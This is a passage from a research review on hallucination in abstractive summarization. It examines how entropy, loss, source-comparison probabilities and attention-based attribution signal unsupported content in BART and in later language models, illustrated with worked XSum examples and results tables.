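To find sentence fusion, Xu and Durrett took context-hard tokens for which no single sentence gave a probability of at least 0.5, then tried every pair of sentences. They counted a token as fusion if some pair raised its probability by at least 0.5 over the best single sentence. They found this in 16.7% of cases on CNN/Daily Mail and 6.0% on XSum.

Xu and Durrett did not specify what the percentages are shares of, but they are more likely to be shares of context-hard tokens than of all tokens. On CNN/Daily Mail, one sentence was nearly always enough for three quarters of tokens. If 16.7% referred to all tokens, fusion would account for two thirds of the remaining quarter, which is hard to believe of a model that mostly copies. The figures therefore don't show that the CNN/Daily Mail summarizer fused sentences more often overall. Most of the cases Xu and Durrett examined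 came from the beginning of the summary, where BART was still selecting its content, so they weren't fusion in the ordinary sense.

One XSum example concerns the British dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin and her horse Valegro. The article's first sentence lists their victories, and the second reports her saying that the Rio Olympics would be the horse's last. The word under test had a probability of at most 0.01 given either sentence alone, but 0.63 given both. BART wrote that Dujardin "says she will retire from the sport after Rio Olympics".

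This is false, as Xu and Durrett pointed out, because the horse was retiring, not the rider. The BBC's *Valegro* (2016) confirms that Dujardin had announced the horse's retirement in 2015. Her own career was to continue with other horses, according to Sky Sports' *Triple Olympic champion Valegro retires after Olympia send off*. Maynez and colleagues would call the summary an intrinsic hallucination. BART used the source but attached the retirement to the wrong subject, so a test for dependence on the source would not flag the error. Xu and Durrett suggested that tracing the sentences behind a claim could still help with detailed fact-checking. Here, it would lead a reader to the sentence about the horse.

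Their other example is the word "UCI", the name of cycling's governing body, in a summary that begins "Britain's Laura Atherton has won the UCI Mountain Bike World Cup". BART predicted the word even though it was not in the article. The probability of "UCI" was 0.16 with the best single sentence and 0.71 with a pair of sentences describing a world champion and her final race.

The first name is wrong, although Xu and Durrett did not comment on it. The rider is Rachel Atherton, as the BBC's *Rachel Atherton completes downhill World Cup's first 'perfect season'* (2016) shows. Both "Rachel" and "UCI" appear in the article's opening sentence, which XSum removes. The sentences that Xu and Durrett printed from the rest of the article give only her surname. BART had to supply both details itself, and it got only the organization right.

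## Later tests, 2021 to 2026: do these signals reveal invented content?

If a summarizer's uncertainty is highest on the words it invents, that uncertainty could help readers find its errors. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021), Xiao and Wang tested this idea on two related tasks, writing captions for photographs and turning Wikipedia tables into sentences. They pointed out that high entropy is a warning sign only when unsuitable words have a large share of the probability.

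In the captions, they checked whether the objects and actions were really in the picture. Errors generally became more common as prediction entropy rose, in all four models they tried. With a Transformer model, 3% of the verbs were wrong at an entropy of 0.8 or less, and 44% at an entropy above 4. For the tables, they compared the 5% of sentences with the highest average entropy, the middle 5% and the lowest 5%. Annotators judged 41.3% of the highest group faithful to the table, compared with 78.9% of the middle group and 99.0% of the lowest. But only 46% of the sentences in the highest group were fluent, so high entropy was partly a sign of garbled text.

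Uncertainty correlated only weakly with hallucination for single words in captions, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.36. The best predictor was disagreement among several separately trained models, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.36. The 2020 study used the entropy of a single model, which cannot isolate this disagreement.

### Entropy at the start of a hallucination

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) returned to XSum to study the question in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, citing the 2020 study as a precedent for using entropy. They ran BART over the 500 summaries written by journalists that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and recorded the model's entropy at each token. Average entropy was 3.115 at the first token of an unsupported span and 2.390 at supported tokens.

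BBC journalists wrote the unsupported words in this test. The result shows that BART is less certain where a journalist added outside information. This is only indirect evidence about the words BART invents.

Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with hallucination. The 2020 study found that entropy tends to rise where a new phrase opens, and an unsupported stretch will often start with a new phrase. The supported tokens include many from the middle of phrases, where entropy is low anyway. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of unsupported phrases with the first tokens of supported ones. The later tokens of unsupported stretches averaged only 2.449, hardly more than supported tokens. (That figure is from an appendix table in which the columns for the two models appear to have switched places, since the other values match the main text only the other way round.)

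Van der Poel and colleagues suspected that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in its training data, whatever the article is about. They therefore changed how BART chooses its next token when entropy reaches a threshold τ:

score(y) = log p(y | source, prefix) − λ log p(y | prefix)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that is not given the source, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Below the threshold, the program uses only the first term, as usual.

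Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are two candidate tokens at an uncertain step. The first has a probability of 0.20 with the source and 0.10 without it, and the second has 0.15 and 0.01. Ordinary decoding ranks the first higher. Under the new rule, the first scores −0.46 and the second 0.41, so the second is chosen because the source raised its probability more.

The gains were small and mixed. BART's ROUGE-L score stayed at 0.372. One automatic measure of factuality, FACTScore, rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while another, FactCC, fell from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues trusted FACTScore more because it relies on a classifier trained for XSum, but they did not ask people to judge the summaries. The effect may have been weak partly because they set the threshold for BART at about 3.6. This was well above the average entropy of the first unsupported tokens, so the penalty probably missed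 many of them.

### When a summarizer learns to add unsupported content

Xu and Durrett also worked with Goyal and colleagues on *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021), a study of how these habits develop during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and a set of radio interviews, and examined each model at ten stages.

The models learned to copy very early. On XSum, BART then came close to the references' level of new wording after 10% of its training. According to an automatic classifier, its factual errors kept increasing gradually after that, so more training led BART to add unsupported content without making its wording more original. On CNN/Daily Mail, neither model used as much new wording as the references at any point.

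BART also learned the unsupported words in XSum's references later than the supported ones, and generally gave them lower probabilities. For a reference about a suspect package at a politician's office in Belfast, BART soon predicted "package" with high confidence but learned "Party", which the article did not support, only later in training.

Goyal and colleagues used this difference to change the training. They fine-tuned BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 steps ignored every token whose loss was in the top half of recent values. The classifier found fewer factual errors in the resulting summaries, while the amount of new wording and the ROUGE scores stayed about the same. Leaving out whole summaries with a high average loss did not help, probably because only three or four words in a 20-word summary are typically wrong. The token-level result is stronger evidence than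 a correlation, because changing which tokens BART learned from changed how often it made errors.

Loss differs from entropy, but both can miss the later tokens of unsupported content. One reference summary called the rugby player Jack Lam a "flanker", a position that the article did not support. BART had a high loss on the first piece, "flank", but a low loss on "er", which was easy to predict from the prefix. A filter based on loss therefore removes "flank" and keeps "er". This may also be why entropy in van der Poel and colleagues' test was high mainly at the first unsupported token.

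### Comparing predictions with and without the source

The other approach is to check whether the source makes a word more likely. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, did this for the names, places, dates and numbers in BART's XSum summaries. They hid each of these entities and computed two probabilities for it:

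- The prior probability comes from pre-trained BART, which sees only the rest of the summary.
- The posterior probability comes from a version of BART that they trained to fill such gaps with the article in view.

Both models see the words before and after the gap, whereas Xu and Durrett used only the prefix. Cao and colleagues expected both models to give a false addition a low probability, because neither the article nor general knowledge supports it.

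To test this, the team labelled 2,838 entities from 800 summaries by hand, using Wikipedia and Google Search where the source article was not enough. The article supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 1.9% misused something from the article.

In one true addition, BART expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Roughly half of BART's additions were true, a much better record than Maynez and colleagues had found for older models, but the comparison is loose because Maynez and colleagues required a whole summary to be true, while Cao and colleagues judged one entity at a time.

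A model trained on XSum assigned high probability to many of the true additions, while one trained on CNN/Daily Mail assigned them very low probability. This suggests that BART learned those facts from XSum's training examples. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model facts as well as the stylistic habits that Xu and Durrett found.

Cao and colleagues gave a simple classifier the two probabilities and a check for whether the entity appeared in the article. The classifier separated false entities from the rest with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for the appearance check alone. It was only slightly better than the check at detecting whether an entity was a hallucination at all, with 93.1% accuracy compared with 92.9%.

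They also removed one piece of information at a time. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Information used | Is the entity false? | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 81.8 | 91.9 |
| Without the prior probability | 80.1 | 91.3 |
| Without the posterior probability | 70.3 | 91.1 |
| Without the appearance check | 77.2 | 74.8 |

Most of the information about whether an entity was true came from its probability given the article. Comparing this with its probability without the article added less than two points. When the classifier had to sort entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it found only 56% of the false ones. Cao and colleagues left out entities taken from the source but used wrongly, so they did not test errors like BART's claim about Dujardin's retirement.

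Later researchers used the same contrast for other purposes. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced context-aware decoding, which compares a language model's predictions with and without the source at every step and favours the words that the source makes more likely. The same year, Gabriele Sarti and colleagues developed PECoRe for machine translation. In two steps similar to those of the 2021 study, it finds the output words that depend on the context, then traces them to particular words in that context.

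### Entropy in current language models

Prompted general models have since displaced fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS. They can summarize an article from an instruction, without training on pairs of BBC articles and summaries. The 2021 map does not apply directly to them because it compared one model before and after that training. Researchers have tested entropy, attention weights and source removal on newer models, though mostly on tasks other than news summarization.

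Later studies usually report their results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared token entropy with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The table shows results for entropy and their strongest probe on two Llama models.

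| Task | Entropy, 8B model | Probe, 8B model | Entropy, 70B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Entropy worked well on short answers and much less well on long ones, probably because a trivia answer contains little besides the fact in question, so uncertainty about the wording is mostly uncertainty about the fact. In a longer text, a model is also uncertain about what to mention next and how to phrase it. The 2020 study found this kind of uncertainty at the start of summary sentences.

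Other results broadly fit this pattern. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combined the average and highest token entropy of an answer into one score. On eight question-answering benchmarks, this score did as well as methods that generate several answers and compare them. By contrast, *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.54 for token entropy alone and 0.81 for a combination of signals. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a figure of 0.55, which is less informative because it comes from the entropy of a small stand-in model rather than the model that wrote the text.

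*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports the most favourable result, a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and hallucination over 2,000 answers based on retrieved documents. It found that 94% of low-entropy answers were factually grounded, while 72% of high-entropy answers contained hallucinations. But 67 of 100 sampled high-entropy failures arose because the search had returned a related passage that contradicted the facts. High entropy may therefore have partly reflected poor search results, which are not a problem when a user supplies the article to be summarized.

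These studies also differ in what they count as an error. Obeso and colleagues checked names, dates and citations against the web, so a true addition to a summary would pass their test even if the article did not support it. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that most work on uncertainty in language models tests it against correctness, which they distinguish from faithfulness to a given text.

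Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, came closer to the original question. They used summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data from three Llama-2 models and a Mistral model, in which annotators had marked the unsupported stretches. Entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 at the first token of an unsupported stretch, but only slightly above 0.5 at later tokens.

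This matches what van der Poel and colleagues had found with BART. A warning at the first word could be enough for a reader, although the results varied widely between responses. Snel and Oh also checked whether a token's position alone could explain the pattern. But they counted positions in supported text from the start of the response, not the start of each phrase, so phrase openings could still account for part of the difference. They did not report results for summarization separately.

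For summarization, even the ranking of uncertainty methods is open to question. In *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Text Summarization?*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 methods against 31 measures of summary quality, using two large language models and one older pre-trained model. They warned that such measures can conflict and recommended using several uncorrelated ones.

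None of these studies compared copied with novel word pairs, so they leave open whether the 2020 study's main result holds for prompted models.

### Tracing text to its source in current models

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) partly retested attention on medical text in *From Attribution to Abstention*. They prompted two models to summarize radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. Like Xu and colleagues in 2020, they combined attention across all layers and heads. For each word of the summary, they found the source sentence that received the most attention. They used these sentences as citations and treated weak attention as a warning that the source might not support the summary.

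The citations agreed well with those chosen by another language model used as the judge. The warnings were less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.77 for a model fine-tuned on medical data but only 0.59 for the general model Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues attributed the difference to medical training, but they compared two different models rather than one model before and after that training.

Withholding the fifth of the medical model's output with the weakest attention raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. These figures imply that about four fifths of the withheld sentences were at least partly unsupported, but that more than half of all such sentences remained in the summaries. Even when the medical model's citations matched the judge's exactly, the judge considered only 63% of the sentences fully supported. BART's sentence about Dujardin was also inaccurate even though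 the model had found the right passage.

Methods that remove parts of the source face a different difficulty, which is that the model may have already learned the content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on cybersecurity documents so the researchers would know which material each model had seen. They then gave the models questions with passages from both those documents and documents outside the training set, and scored the passages with four attribution methods.

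The scores changed considerably after a model was fine-tuned on some of the material. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores also could not show whether a passage contained new or already learned information. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is because deleting a passage does not delete what the model has learned, so its answer may stay the same even if the passage fully supports it.

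Whether this is a failure depends on what the scores are for. If a model no longer needs a passage, a low score may correctly describe how it produced its answer. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that the passage offers no support. Trinh and colleagues wanted attribution to capture support as well, and all four methods fell short of that standard. The team also ran removal tests on CNN/Daily Mail articles, without controlling what the models already knew. In those tests, ContextCite, the best method, predicted the effects of removing text well, at 0.85 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

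Xu and Durrett had partly avoided the problem in 2021 by tracing only tokens that BART predicted differently without the article. A model that knows more about the news would probably leave fewer such tokens to trace. For the other tokens, removing the article would show only that the model did not need it, and a reader would still have to check whether the article supports them.
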